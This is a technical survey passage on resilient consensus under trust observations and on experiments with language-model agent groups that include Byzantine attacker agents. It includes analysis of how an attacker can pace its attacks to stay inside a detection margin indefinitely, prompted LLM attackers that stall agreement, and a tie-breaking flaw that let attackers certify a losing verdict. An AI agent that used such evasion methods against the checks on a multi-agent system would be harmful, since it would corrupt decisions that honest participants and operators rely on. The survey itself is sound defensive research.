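This has a finite sum only if ε is greater than 1. The proof requires only that ε be positive, because the ½ in the exponent is mistaken for a constant factor in front of the expression. With ε = 0.005, the terms shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, so their sum is infinite. The bound for compromised neighbours has the same problem.

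There is a simple repair. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to t + 1 differences, each of which can range over an interval of length 2. If scores from different neighbours in the same round are also independent, the inequality can instead treat the 2(t + 1) scores separately, each with a range of length 1. The exponent doubles, and the bound becomes

$$|N_i|\; e^{-\xi_t^2/(t+1)}=|N_i|\,(t+1)^{-(1+\varepsilon)}$$

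Its sum is finite for every positive ε, as intended. However, the listed assumptions include independence over time but not between neighbours, and a burst of interference affecting several links at once would violate the extra condition.

The alternative is to keep the printed bound and choose ε above 1. This widens the margin by a factor of about 1.4 and more than doubles the time an attacker can stay inside it.

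The margin used by Aydın and colleagues doesn't have this problem. Their bound for honest neighbours contains $e^{-\xi^2(t+1)^{2\gamma-1}/2}$, which shrinks faster than any power of $t$, so the sum is finite with or without the factor of ½ in the exponent.

### How long detection takes

With a constant attack rate p, the attacker's expected distance from an honest neighbour is 0.4p(t + 1). Setting this equal to the margin shows roughly when the agent begins to notice the attacker. At that point it is still about as likely as not to trust the attacker, if it has only one honest neighbour to compare it with. The proof requires twice the margin, which takes several times longer. With ε = 0.005, the numbers of rounds are:

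| Attack rate | Average score | Expected distance reaches the margin | Expected distance reaches twice the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 18 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 120 | 650 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 420 | 2,140 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 5,400 | 25,500 |

Halving the attack rate makes detection take more than four times as long, because the attacker falls behind half as fast while the margin keeps widening. In simulations by Akgün and colleagues, agents took about 20 rounds on average to detect constant attackers, close to the first figure in the table.

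The expected distance reaches the margin after about 49 rounds at an attack rate of 1, 280 rounds at 0.5 and 950 rounds at 0.3, with ε just above 1, as the printed proof requires.

A narrower margin would detect such an attacker sooner. In their simulations, Aydın and colleagues used $0.15(t+1)^{0.7}$, which is only 3.8 after 100 rounds, compared with 21.5 for the newer margin. By then, an attacker that is active 30% of the time would be about 12 points behind, far outside the narrower margin. However, honest neighbours can also fall outside it. When attackers were active in 80% of rounds, Aydın and colleagues found that the remaining errors came mainly from agents wrongly ignoring honest neighbours. Their formula grows faster in the long run, but with these parameters it gives the narrower margin for roughly the first 15 million rounds, so long-run growth is a poor guide to how the two margins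 compare in a real deployment.

Agents that know the difference between the two means could use a margin that grows in proportion to time, such as 0.2(t + 1) in the example. Akgün and colleagues point out that the probability of each kind of mistake can then fall geometrically over time if attackers strike in every round. But an attacker that strikes in fewer than half of the rounds falls behind by less than 0.2 per round on average, so it stays inside the margin forever, just as it would pass a fixed threshold of 0.5.

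### Attackers that slow down

The attack rate does not have to stay above a fixed minimum. The total $\sum p_m(k)$ only has to grow fast enough to keep ahead of the margin. Akgün and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose rate falls as

$$p_m(t)=\frac{1}{(t+1)^c}$$

For c below 1, the expected number of attacks up to round t grows like $(t+1)^{1-c}$, while the margin grows slightly faster than $(t+1)^{1/2}$. This number therefore outgrows the margin when c is below ½, and the agents eventually identify the attacker with probability 1.

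The "eventually" in the theorem can mean a very long time. With scores averaging 0.7 and 0.3, the attacker's expected distance reaches the margin after about 155 rounds if c = 0.2, about 3,100 if c = 0.3, and about 136 million if c = 0.4. The theorem applies equally to all three cases.

For c from ½ to 1, the guarantee no longer applies, but the attacker's probabilities of attacking still sum to infinity. If it decides independently in each round, the second Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that it attacks infinitely often with probability 1. For c above 1, it attacks only a finite number of times.

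In this middle range, if scores from different neighbours are independent, the agents almost surely end up trusting the attacker permanently. The attacker's expected distance stays so far inside the margin that the argument that protects honest neighbours also applies to the attacker. With c = 1, an attacker strikes only about 14 times in the first million rounds. But in the earlier example of plain averaging, where each false 50 closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 50, 14 attacks would move the honest agents from a nominal value of 20 to about 49.5.

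Akgün and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a different margin might cover somewhat more attackers. But it could not help much for c above ½ if agents judge neighbours only by the sum of their scores. The attacker's sum then falls behind more slowly than the sums of two honest neighbours drift apart by chance, so agents cannot reliably tell the attacker from an honest neighbour.

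In the simulations, honest scores never fall below 0.4, but two-thirds of attacking scores do. An agent that knew this could identify an attacker with certainty the first time it received a score below 0.4, however rarely that neighbour attacked. The algorithm doesn't use this information, because it assumes only that honest and attacking scores have different means.

The condition on attack rates can also exclude attackers that the algorithm would catch, because it uses the *lowest* probability of an attack over all possible histories. Suppose an attacker attacks with probability ½ in each round, but never in the round after an attack. After the first round, this lowest probability, $p_m(k)$, is always 0, because in one of the possible histories the attacker has just attacked. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will detect it. But it attacks in a third of all rounds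 on average, so its sum will drop below the margin in much the same way as that of an attacker with a constant rate of one third.

The more serious gap is that an attacker that knows the margin can count its own attacks and limit them to keep its expected distance at half the margin. In the example, that allows about 104 attacks in the first 1,000 rounds (about one round in ten) and 380 in the first 10,000 (about one in 26). The algorithm forces such an attacker to strike less and less often, but gives honest agents no reason to stop trusting it.

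## What value do the honest agents settle on, and how strong is the guarantee?

Under the assumptions of the previous section, honest agents eventually stop misjudging their neighbours. From then on, they average only with one another. Akgün and colleagues prove that they then converge to a common value with probability 1, but that value depends on how far the attackers had shifted their values by then.

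In this model, all starting values and messages lie between −η and η, and every agent knows η, so a value outside this interval would immediately expose its sender. An honest agent that trusts q neighbours gives each of them the weight 1/max(q + 1, κ) and gives the remaining weight to its own value. The designer chooses κ, which caps the weight of any one neighbour at 1/κ. A large κ limits each attacker's influence per round, but also slows averaging among honest agents.

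### The honest part and the attackers' part

Let x(t) be the list of honest agents' values, A(k) the weights they give one another in round k, B(k) the weights they give compromised neighbours, and u(k) the values those neighbours send. Averaging starts at a time T₀, explained below. Then

$$x(t)=A(t-1)\cdots A(T_0-1)\,x(0)+\sum_{k=T_0-1}^{t-1}A(t-1)\cdots A(k+1)\,B(k)\,u(k)$$

The first term is what remains of the honest agents' starting values. The second is the sum of the attackers' contributions so far, each averaged among the honest agents in the rounds after it arrived.

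The earlier four-agent example shows how the two parts change. The honest agents start at 10, 20 and 30, and the fourth agent always sends 50. Suppose the honest agents trust it for some number of rounds and then ignore it for good:

| Rounds of trust | Honest part | Attacker's part | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 15 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 28.9 | 37.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 47.2 | 48.3 |

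After the last mistake, B(k) is zero, so the attackers' part receives no new contributions. From then on, A(k) is constant and meets the conditions under which plain averaging reaches a common value, so each part converges separately.

However, nothing pulls the agents back towards their starting values. After three rounds of trust, the final value of 37.3 is already outside the honest range of 10 to 30. Akgün and colleagues and Aydın and colleagues point out that the final value can leave this range. It is only guaranteed to lie between −η and η. Yemini and colleagues state that the honest part ends up between the lowest and highest honest starting values, but this isn't always true, since the honest part in the table is 8.4, which is below 10. While an agent gives weight to an attacker, the weights it gives to honest agents add up to less than 1, so the honest part shrinks.

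### Waiting before averaging starts

The agents can avoid early damage by waiting until time T₀ to start averaging. Before then, they exchange messages and collect trust observations but keep their starting values. If the last mistake happens during this wait, the attackers' part is zero and the honest agents reach exactly the nominal value, which trimming cannot guarantee however long it runs.

Waiting works well against constant attackers. In the earlier example, their expected distance from an honest neighbour reached the margin after 18 rounds. For an attacker active in 30% of rounds, this took about 420 rounds, so a short wait does little.

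A long wait also helps an attacker that behaves normally until averaging starts, because the margin keeps growing during the wait. If the attacker then attacks in every round, its expected distance takes about 42 rounds to reach the margin after a wait of 25 rounds, and about 235 after a wait of 1,000. Either is enough time to do nearly all the damage it can. The theorem on eventual agreement still applies to this attacker, because it requires frequent attacks only from some point on, but the deviation bound below does not, because it requires the attacks to have added up by the time averaging starts.

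### The deviation bound, term by term

Let $n_h$ and $n_c$ be the numbers of honest and compromised agents. The bound uses the Hurwitz zeta function,

$$\zeta(s,a)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{(k+a)^s}$$

which here adds up the bounds on the probability of a mistake from the end of the wait onwards. Akgün and colleagues obtain

$$Q=n_h^2\,n\,\zeta(1+\varepsilon_1,T_0-1)+R,\qquad R=n_h n_c\,\zeta(1+\varepsilon_2,T_0-1)$$

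Q is an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes after the wait, and therefore on the probability of making any. Its first term covers honest neighbours that an agent wrongly ignores, and R covers attackers it wrongly trusts. The constant ε₁ sets the width of the margin, and ε₂ describes how often compromised agents must attack.

Their Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every honest agent ends up less than

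$$\Delta=2\left(\frac{2\eta}{\delta}\,Q+\frac{\eta}{\kappa\delta}\,R\right)$$

from the nominal value. In the first term, 2η is the largest possible distance between two values, so a single mistake counts as if it did the maximum damage. In the second, η/κ is the most that one trusted attacker can contribute in one round. The division by δ comes from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. The factor of 2 in front splits the allowed failure probability between the two terms.

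Whenever Theorem 1 is informative, Q alone gives a better guarantee. If the agents make no mistake after the wait, which has probability at least 1 − Q, they reach exactly the nominal value. Since no two values can differ by more than 2η, Theorem 1 is informative only if Δ is below 2η. That requires Q to be below δ/2, so the agents then reach exactly the nominal value with probability above 1 − δ/2.

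Yemini and colleagues derived the corresponding limit for constant attackers and a fixed threshold of one half. If honest and attacking transmissions both have mean scores at a distance d from the threshold, it is

$$(n_h^2+n_h n_c)\,\frac{e^{-2T_0d^2}}{1-e^{-2d^2}}$$

For 20 honest and 30 compromised agents with d = 0.2, this guarantees that the honest agents settle on exactly the nominal value with at least 92% probability after a wait of 150 rounds, and above 99.8% after 200. After 25 rounds it guarantees nothing. The bound on the chance of failure shrinks exponentially, more than halving with every ten additional rounds.

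### How fast the values come together

Theorem 2 of Akgün and colleagues concerns speed. If z is the common limit, then with probability greater than 1 − Q,

$$\lVert x(t)-z\mathbf{1}\rVert_\nu\le 2\eta\,(\tau-T_0+2)\,\rho_2^{\,t-\tau}$$

for every τ from T₀ − 1 to t. The left side is a root-mean-square distance from the limit, in which each honest agent counts according to its influence on the nominal value. The theorem does not define ρ₂. It is presumably the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the weight matrix that the honest agents use once they make no more mistakes. This number is below 1 and is smaller in better-connected networks.

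The right side grows with τ, so the best choice is always τ = T₀ − 1, which leaves

$$2\eta\,\rho_2^{\,t-T_0+1}$$

With η = 4 and ρ₂ = 0.9, for example, the distance falls below 0.01 after 64 rounds of averaging. If the agents make a mistake after the wait, the theorem doesn't limit how long they take. For the expected distance, Akgün and colleagues therefore add 2ηQ to the bound.

### What happened in the simulations

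Akgün and colleagues simulated 20 honest and 30 compromised agents. The honest agents formed a ring with 20 extra links, and each compromised agent had a 20% chance of a link to any other agent. An honest agent had about four honest and six compromised neighbours on average. Starting values were random numbers between −4 and 4, κ was 10, and averaging started at T₀ = 25. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the results are averages over 100 runs on the same network.

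When attacking, a compromised agent sent 4, the highest permitted value. In other rounds it followed an ordinary averaging rule. This is milder than the theory allows, since a compromised agent there may send any permitted value even in rounds that do not count as attacks. There were four attack patterns:

| Pattern | Probability of attack | How long honest agents trusted the attackers |
|---|---|---|
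| Constant | 1 | about 20 rounds on average |
| Half the time | 0.5 | longer |
| Rising over time, according to the text | 0.99 at first, falling to 0.61, according to the formula | longer |
| Falling as past attacks add up | 1 at first, about 0.32 by round 100 and 0.24 by round 200 | longer, with exclusions slowing down |

In all four cases the honest agents had nearly agreed by round 200, but not on the nominal value. Attackers that stayed trusted longer caused larger deviations. Constant attackers did less damage because the agents had excluded most of them before averaging began.

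Akgün and colleagues describe the third pattern as an attack rate that rises over time, but their printed formula, $0.3+\ln(1+e^{-0.005t})$, falls. If they had run the formula as printed, these attackers would have reached the margin at about round 21, almost as early as the constant ones. The reported delay suggests that the simulation used a different formula.

In the fourth pattern, the attack rate is so low that the attacker's expected distance from an honest neighbour, about $0.98\sqrt{(t+1)\ln(t+1)}$, always stays just below the margin of about $1.002\sqrt{(t+1)\ln(t+1)}$. An agent can still exclude such an attacker when chance puts one of its honest neighbours far enough ahead, but a sizeable share of these attackers should still be trusted at round 200. However, Akgün and colleagues report that both kinds of mistake were close to zero by then.

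They also note that the deviations stayed bounded and hardly changed after round 50. A rough calculation suggests that this is because the honest agents were almost at 4 by then, far from the nominal value (here the plain average of the 20 starting values), which is usually close to 0. An honest agent that trusts all ten of its neighbours gives each a weight of 1/11. If six of them send 4 half the time, they move the agent about 27% of the remaining distance to 4 in every round. By round 50, 25 rounds of averaging would have brought it almost all the way.

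### The bounds with the simulation's numbers

These settings make the first term of Q equal to 20,000 × ζ(1.005, 24), or about 3.9 million. Theorem 1 then limits the deviation to about 63 million divided by δ, although two values can differ by at most 8. Theorem 2's guarantee holds with a probability greater than minus 3.9 million. Any outcome of the simulation would have been consistent with both theorems, so the simulation cannot confirm them.

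Even these figures assume the repair described in the previous section, without which the sum is infinite.

The main problem is that ε₁ is so small that the terms of the zeta function shrink almost as slowly as 1/k, whose sum is infinite. Waiting longer therefore barely reduces Q, and the agents would have to wait about $10^{1320}$ rounds for it to fall below 1. Counting only the links that exist, instead of every possible pair of agents, would reduce Q by a factor of about 25, which is far too little.

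The value of ε₂ doesn't satisfy the theorem's own condition, which is

$$\sqrt{1+\varepsilon_2}\ge\frac{2\sqrt{1+\varepsilon_1}}{E_L-E_M}$$

where $E_L-E_M$ is the difference between the mean scores, here 0.4. This requires ε₂ to be at least 24.1, but the simulation used 5. With 24.1, the expected number of attacks must be at least $\sqrt{25.1(t+1)\ln(t+1)}$, which exceeds the number of rounds until about round 120. Not even a constant attacker can attack that often, so the theorem doesn't cover a wait of 25 rounds for any of the four patterns.

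R also contains a mistake. At the smallest permitted ε₂, the error bound for attackers justifies an exponent of only 1 + ε₁, not 1 + ε₂. With these settings, the correction raises the final bound by about 3%.

A wider margin would give a usable guarantee. With ε₁ = 2, and again assuming the repair, the agents reach exactly the nominal value with probability at least about 95% if they wait about 460 rounds and all compromised agents attack constantly. The theorem's condition first holds after about 2,300 rounds for an attack rate of 0.5, and after about 7,400 for a rate of 0.3. The wider margin also lets attackers stay trusted for longer, which is harmless only if the agents do wait.

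The 2024 version by Aydın and colleagues does not have the problem with infinite sums, but its guarantee can be just as impractical. With the same 50 agents and the margin from their simulations, their upper bound on the probability of a mistake falls below 1 only after the agents wait about 260 million rounds. Akgün and colleagues also mention a gossip algorithm for intermittent attacks. It avoids early damage by assuming that no agent misbehaves at the start, and it needs information from neighbours' neighbours.

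None of this undermines the repaired theorem on eventual agreement. It requires only that the mistake probabilities have a finite sum, however large, and it holds for any number of compromised agents, provided they attack often enough. The honest agents can use different margins. In the simulation, on one network and with scores that match the assumptions, the honest agents agreed within 200 rounds even when most agents were compromised. Neither the theorem nor the simulation shows that the agreed value is close to the nominal one.

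### Compared with trimming

Trimming would not have worked in the simulated network, because a typical honest agent had more compromised neighbours than honest ones. Trust observations remove the classical limits on the number of compromised agents, but the agents give up other guarantees in return:

| | Trimming | Trust observations |
|---|---|---|
| Honest majority | needed; more than two-thirds if all agents are linked and attackers may equivocate | not needed |
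| Graph condition | a robust graph, or the partition condition | honest agents connected through one another |
| Knowledge of f | needed | not needed |
| Final value | always within the honest starting range | within [−η, η]; exactly nominal if all mistakes end during the wait |
| Side information | none | a noisy score for every transmission |
| Attack timing | any | frequent enough to lower the total score |

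In the four-agent example where the attacker always sends 50, the 1986 trimming rule brought the honest agents to 25. If the honest agents use trust observations but don't wait before starting, they may trust the attacker for about 18 rounds and end near 49.8. If they wait until they have excluded the attacker, they reach exactly 20.

An agent could combine the two methods by trimming the values of the neighbours it currently trusts. Early attacks could then move the agreed value only within the honest range, but only if f and the graph met the conditions for trimming. The simulated network would not have met them, at least until the agents had excluded most of the attackers.

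## Do language-model agents reach agreement when simply asked to?

The guarantees so far apply to honest agents that follow a fixed rule. An agent built on a language model usually has no such rule. A program sends the model a *prompt*, a text with the goal, the instructions and the latest messages, and reads the agent's next value from the reply. The model may average the values it receives, copy a neighbour, follow the majority or do something different in every round.

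In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The honest agents had no reason to prefer one number over another.

### The rules of the game

Each honest agent starts with a random number, and the agents work in synchronous rounds. In each round, an agent reads a summary of the previous round, which gives each agent's number and a shortened version of its reasons. It then sends all the others a new number with a short justification, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

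Berdoz and colleagues call the result *valid consensus* if the game stops while all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. If the game stops without meeting these conditions, the result is invalid, which is a safety failure. If the 50 rounds run out first, the result is a liveness failure.

Attackers can send any number and any justification, but each must send the same message to everyone. This makes the task easy for ordinary software, because all agents see the same list of numbers and could each pick the median (the lower of the two middle numbers if the count is even). The honest agents would then agree after one exchange, however many attackers there were. If most agents were honest, the chosen number would also lie between the lowest and highest numbers the honest agents sent.

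Nobody gave the agents such a rule. The instructions told each honest agent to look at what most agents were proposing and to propose a value that would help reach consensus. In the first round there is usually no most common number, because the starting numbers are random. The agents could agree on any of these numbers, but they all have to pick the same one.

### Results without attackers

Berdoz and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents and with two versions of the prompt. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without attackers ended in valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. They report 25 runs per configuration, but these twelve configurations presumably had 50 each, since 25 would make only 300 runs.

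The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Some decline is expected when a single deviating agent makes a run fail. If each agent independently had a 98% chance of ending on the group's number, four agents would all match 92% of the time, sixteen agents 72% and a hundred agents 13%.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents have to combine data spread among them. In one case, 49 of 50 agents submitted the answer 619 and one submitted 631. In another, 86 of 100 agents gave the same answer, but the other 14 gave 11 different answers between them.

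### A warning compared with a promise

Only one of the two prompt versions warned agents that the network might contain Byzantine agents. With Qwen3-14B, 59.1% of runs succeeded with the warning and 75.4% without it, although no run in either set contained an attacker. Groups without the warning also converged in half the time. Each percentage comes from about 150 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

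The second version of the prompt, as printed in the appendix, tells the agents that none of them are Byzantine, that everyone is honest and that they should trust one another, though Berdoz and colleagues describe it as omitting any mention of Byzantine agents. The experiment therefore compares a prompt that warns of Byzantine agents with one that rules them out. Part of the difference in results may come from that reassurance, and a prompt that doesn't raise the subject might give a result in between.

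El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a four-player game. Each player earns 10 points if all four cooperate. If anyone refuses, those who cooperated earn nothing. A player who refuses always earns 3 points. Every player broadcasts one word before choosing.

El Mir and colleagues let players see only the messages of two neighbours. All four players cooperated in 5% of rounds when they were told about this limit, and in every round when they were not. The prompt that didn't mention the limit also left out the number of players, so the announcement wasn't the only difference between the two prompts. Distrust is also more reasonable in this game than in the one with numbers, because a player loses points by trusting the wrong partner.

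### Adding attackers

Berdoz and colleagues then placed one to four attackers beside eight honest agents, all running Qwen3-14B. The success rate collapsed with just one attacker. Most failed runs timed out, and few stopped on an invalid result.

The paper concludes that attackers mainly damage liveness, but its attackers were instructed to do that. They were told they would win if the honest agents ended with different numbers or ran out of time, and lose if the honest agents all held the same number. An attacker that tries to steer the group to a particular number might cause more invalid results and fewer timeouts.

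The rule for stopping also contributes to the timeouts. It counts the votes of all agents, including attackers, whose instructions describe voting to continue as usually the best choice. If no attacker votes to stop, the eight honest agents face these requirements:

| Attackers | Agents in total | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who can vote to continue without blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
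| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four attackers, every honest agent has to vote to stop in the same round, so a group can agree on a valid number and still time out. Occasional votes to continue would only delay the result. If each honest agent independently voted to stop with 90% probability once they all agreed, all eight would vote to stop together in 43% of rounds, and at least once within five rounds about 94% of the time. But one honest agent that always votes to continue blocks the group until the deadline.

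The instructions gave honest agents a reason to do this. One line of the prompt requires *all* agents to propose the same value to win, which is impossible as long as an attacker proposes a different one, so an agent that follows this line will never vote to stop. The same prompt later requires agreement only among the honest agents, and the separate voting prompt adds that Byzantine agents may never agree and that this is okay.

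The group needs six honest votes to stop whether it has one attacker or none, so the voting threshold can't explain the collapse with a single attacker. The honest agents must have either failed to settle on one number or failed to recognise that they had.

With four attackers among twelve agents, the group is also one agent short of the 13 that the 3f + 1 bound requires. The shortfall matters less here because the bound is for attackers that can send different agents different messages. These attackers could not, so twelve agents that took the middle number would still have agreed.

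The requirement that the final number be one an honest agent started with is stricter than the validity condition behind the 3f + 1 bound. No protocol can guarantee that the requirement is met here, even against one attacker. Suppose eight honest agents start with eight different numbers, and the attacker invents a ninth and otherwise behaves honestly. Nothing distinguishes the invented number from the others, so any rule that picks one of the nine might pick it. Invalid results were rare, so this problem had little effect on the measured success rates.

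### Fifteen honest agents and no vote

A game without a vote shows more directly whether the agents' numbers converge. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) let agents exchange numbers for a fixed number of rounds and checked whether all honest agents held the same one. They used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, with 15 honest agents and a growing number of attackers, each instructed to push either high or low. Agents saw only the previous round's numbers, without reasons, and the honest agents were prompted to move towards the bulk of the other proposals.

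Anand and Pappas count any common final number as valid consensus, even one that no agent started with or that an attacker suggested, so their success rates can't be compared directly with those of Berdoz and colleagues. But they require the final numbers to match exactly. A run in which fourteen agents end at 25 and one at 26 fails, just like one in which the agents end at opposite extremes.

With 15 honest agents, the 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven attackers. In the main experiment, which had 30 runs for each number of attackers, the success rate fell steadily as attackers were added, and groups failed well below that limit. Anand and Pappas also varied the number of rounds and the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choice is. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the unprotected agents agreed. The last row comes from the unfiltered comparison runs in a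 separate test of a filter.

| Setting | No attackers | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 50% | – | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 30% | – | – |
| Temperature 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 10 rounds | 70% | 40% | – | 0% | 10% |
| 20 rounds | 80% | 70% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 30 rounds | 90% | 20% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison runs | 60% | 30% | 20% | – | – |

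Each cell is based on only ten runs. A result of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%, and 4 out of 10 with a rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. The rows for temperature 0.5, for 10 rounds and for the comparison runs may well describe the same setting, but their success rates with two attackers are 10%, 40% and 30%.

Some patterns are too large to be noise. With six attackers, which is within the bound, none of the 30 runs succeeded, and extra rounds made no difference. Temperature also seems to matter more than Anand and Pappas suggest when they write that the failure persists across temperatures. Two attackers prevented agreement in every run at a temperature of 0.7, but did not visibly change the success rate at 0.3.

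They also tried a network in which some pairs of agents had no link. The unprotected agents in this network often agreed when there were up to four attackers, and less often when there were more. Four is the largest number of attackers for which the network meets the partition condition described earlier.

The 3f + 1 theorem guarantees only that a suitable protocol exists, so none of these failures contradicts it. Taking the middle number would have been enough here, because these attackers also sent everyone the same number. But the prompted agents did not follow that rule or any other that has been proven to work. Anand and Pappas draw the same conclusion.

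### Other tests with only honest agents

Earlier experiments had more favourable results. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave agents running GPT-3.5 random positions between 0 and 100 and asked them to gather at one point. The agents could see one another's positions but received no instructions on strategy. They agreed in most runs. They usually moved to the average of all positions, so they tended to finish near the average of the starting positions.

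The failures resembled known problems with averaging. Two agents sometimes kept moving to each other's previous position and so never met. An agent that refused to move pulled the others towards it. In one run, an agent went to 81 because it wrongly concluded that all the others were going there, and the others gradually followed.

In 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, Chen and colleagues found that larger groups ended closer to the average of their starting numbers. This is compatible with the finding that larger groups agree less often, because Chen and colleagues measured where the groups ended up rather than how often every agent matched. Many of their successful runs would have counted as invalid in the game of Berdoz and colleagues, because the average is often a number that no agent started with.

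In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested agents that could write only to their neighbours. In one task, groups of 4, 8 or 16 had to choose the same answer, 0 or 1. They had enough rounds for information from any agent to reach all the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every instance, while Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 69% and Llama 4 Scout 67%.

The high scores partly reflect an easy task. Either answer counts as long as everyone gives it, so agents that all tend to answer 1 could succeed without exchanging useful information. The same models did much worse when neighbours had to choose different groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 99% of the agreement instances but 62% of the group-choice instances. Grötschla and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash in larger networks, where its success rate on all five tasks fell to nearly zero at 100 agents.

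In the transcripts, some agents settled on a common strategy too late to carry it out. Others assumed a strategy in the first round and followed it to the end without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, which usually helped but sometimes spread false information about the network.

Large groups can agree under easier conditions. An experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, described in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, gave agents two meaningless options and never asked them to agree. The agents took turns seeing what all the others had chosen and choosing again. Most models favoured the more popular option, so a small initial lead could grow until every agent had made the same choice. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, but groups of 1,000 agents running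 Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed.

These agents had two advantages over those in the network tests. They could see the whole group, and they moved one at a time, so two of them could not swap choices in the same round. The agents in Berdoz and colleagues' study could also see the whole group, but they all moved at once and had 51 numbers to choose from.

Agreement does not show that the answer is correct. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups running some small models confidently agreed on false claims.

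### Newer models

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, in a game where 36 agents must all choose red or all choose blue within 50 rounds. Half would earn slightly more from red and half from blue, but nobody earns anything unless they all agree. Each agent sees only its neighbours' colours. In some versions, agents can also send messages to their neighbours or to the whole network.

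GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games (about 72%). Six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%). In comparable experiments, groups of people succeeded in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the majority of its neighbours more consistently than the open models did and gave up its preferred colour more readily.

Size did not reliably predict performance among the open models. When agents could write to the whole network, the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, matched or outperformed people, as did the much larger Mistral Large. None of the GPT-5.6 Sol games allowed messages to the whole network, so the overall percentages, if anything, understate its lead.

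In one type of network, Jones and colleagues divided the 36 agents into nine tightly connected groups of four, with a single link from each group to the next. Without messages, GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in none of the 30 games on this network. In the other five conditions, it succeeded in 129 of 150 games, or 86%. Most of an agent's neighbours belong to its own group, so a single outside neighbour can't change the majority, as in the six-agent network where trimming stalled.

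*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents with different jobs, such as architect and security reviewer, had to agree on the design of a software system. Each expressed its position as six numbers between 0 and 1. The agents counted as in approximate agreement once a measure of their disagreement, which started at about 0.7 to 0.8, fell to 0.05.

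Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas ran each of three models once under each of three communication schemes. Eight of the nine runs reached the target, and the ninth, with Claude Opus 4.8, ended at 0.055 after overrunning its text budget. But the prompt included an instruction for agents to move towards consensus in every round without giving up their core values. In tests without the instruction to compromise, disagreement often grew.

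The agents also received a weight for each neighbour as a guideline. When every agent communicated with every other, averaging with exactly those weights would have cut disagreement to a quarter in each round, reaching the target in two or three rounds. GPT-5.4-Mini took 12 rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash took nine, so the agents were moving toward agreement without computing the weighted average. Part of the delay was by design, since their instructions also told them to defend their priorities.

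None of these games with newer models included an attacker. The number-agreement tests with attackers used small open models, with 3 and 14 billion parameters. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the older open models shows that one model's success rate does not reliably predict another's, so we cannot infer from those tests whether a group running a 2026 frontier model would reach agreement with an attacker among its members.

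## Which assumptions of the theorems do language-model agents break?

A consensus theorem guarantees agreement only for groups that meet its assumptions. If the agents are servers running a well-tested program, engineers can check most of these assumptions in advance. Groups of language-model agents break several of them, some of which are much easier to restore than others.

### Honest agents carry out the rule

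A language model samples its reply, so even an agent that nobody has attacked may sometimes break the protocol's rule. When it does, it counts towards f.

Suppose a group of seven agents can tolerate two that break the rule, and each agent independently has a 5% chance of breaking it at some point in a run. The group then exceeds its limit in about 0.4% of runs, or about 3% if one of the seven is an attacker.

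A designer can avoid these slips by letting ordinary code run the protocol. The model only proposes a value, while a program signs and sends the messages, counts the votes and applies the decision rule. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) describes such a system for committees of models that judge whether evidence supports a claim. Each model returns a verdict with its reasons. The code records a decision only if at least 2f + 1 agents sign it. Otherwise, the round ends without a decision.

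But code also carries out a flawed rule exactly as written. Xu and Ounis found that two attackers could turn a losing verdict into a certified one in their own system. Eight honest agents were split five to three, and both attackers joined the three, tying the vote at five each. The published tie-breaking rule favoured the attackers' side, and five votes were enough for a certificate with f = 2. The fix was to refuse a decision unless one verdict leads by at least one vote. In tests, this reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most two percentage points.

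Code also needs values it can compare, such as the identical bytes that servers send when they agree. Language models that agree may write quite different sentences. Xu and Ounis represented the agents' written reasons as vectors, with smaller angles between texts that are closer in meaning. One honest text in ten lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest texts, while typical attacks lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians away, so no cut-off could keep the honest texts and exclude the attacks. A stricter output format reduced the spread of the honest texts about twentyfold, which made the attacks stand out.

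### Failures are few and not shared

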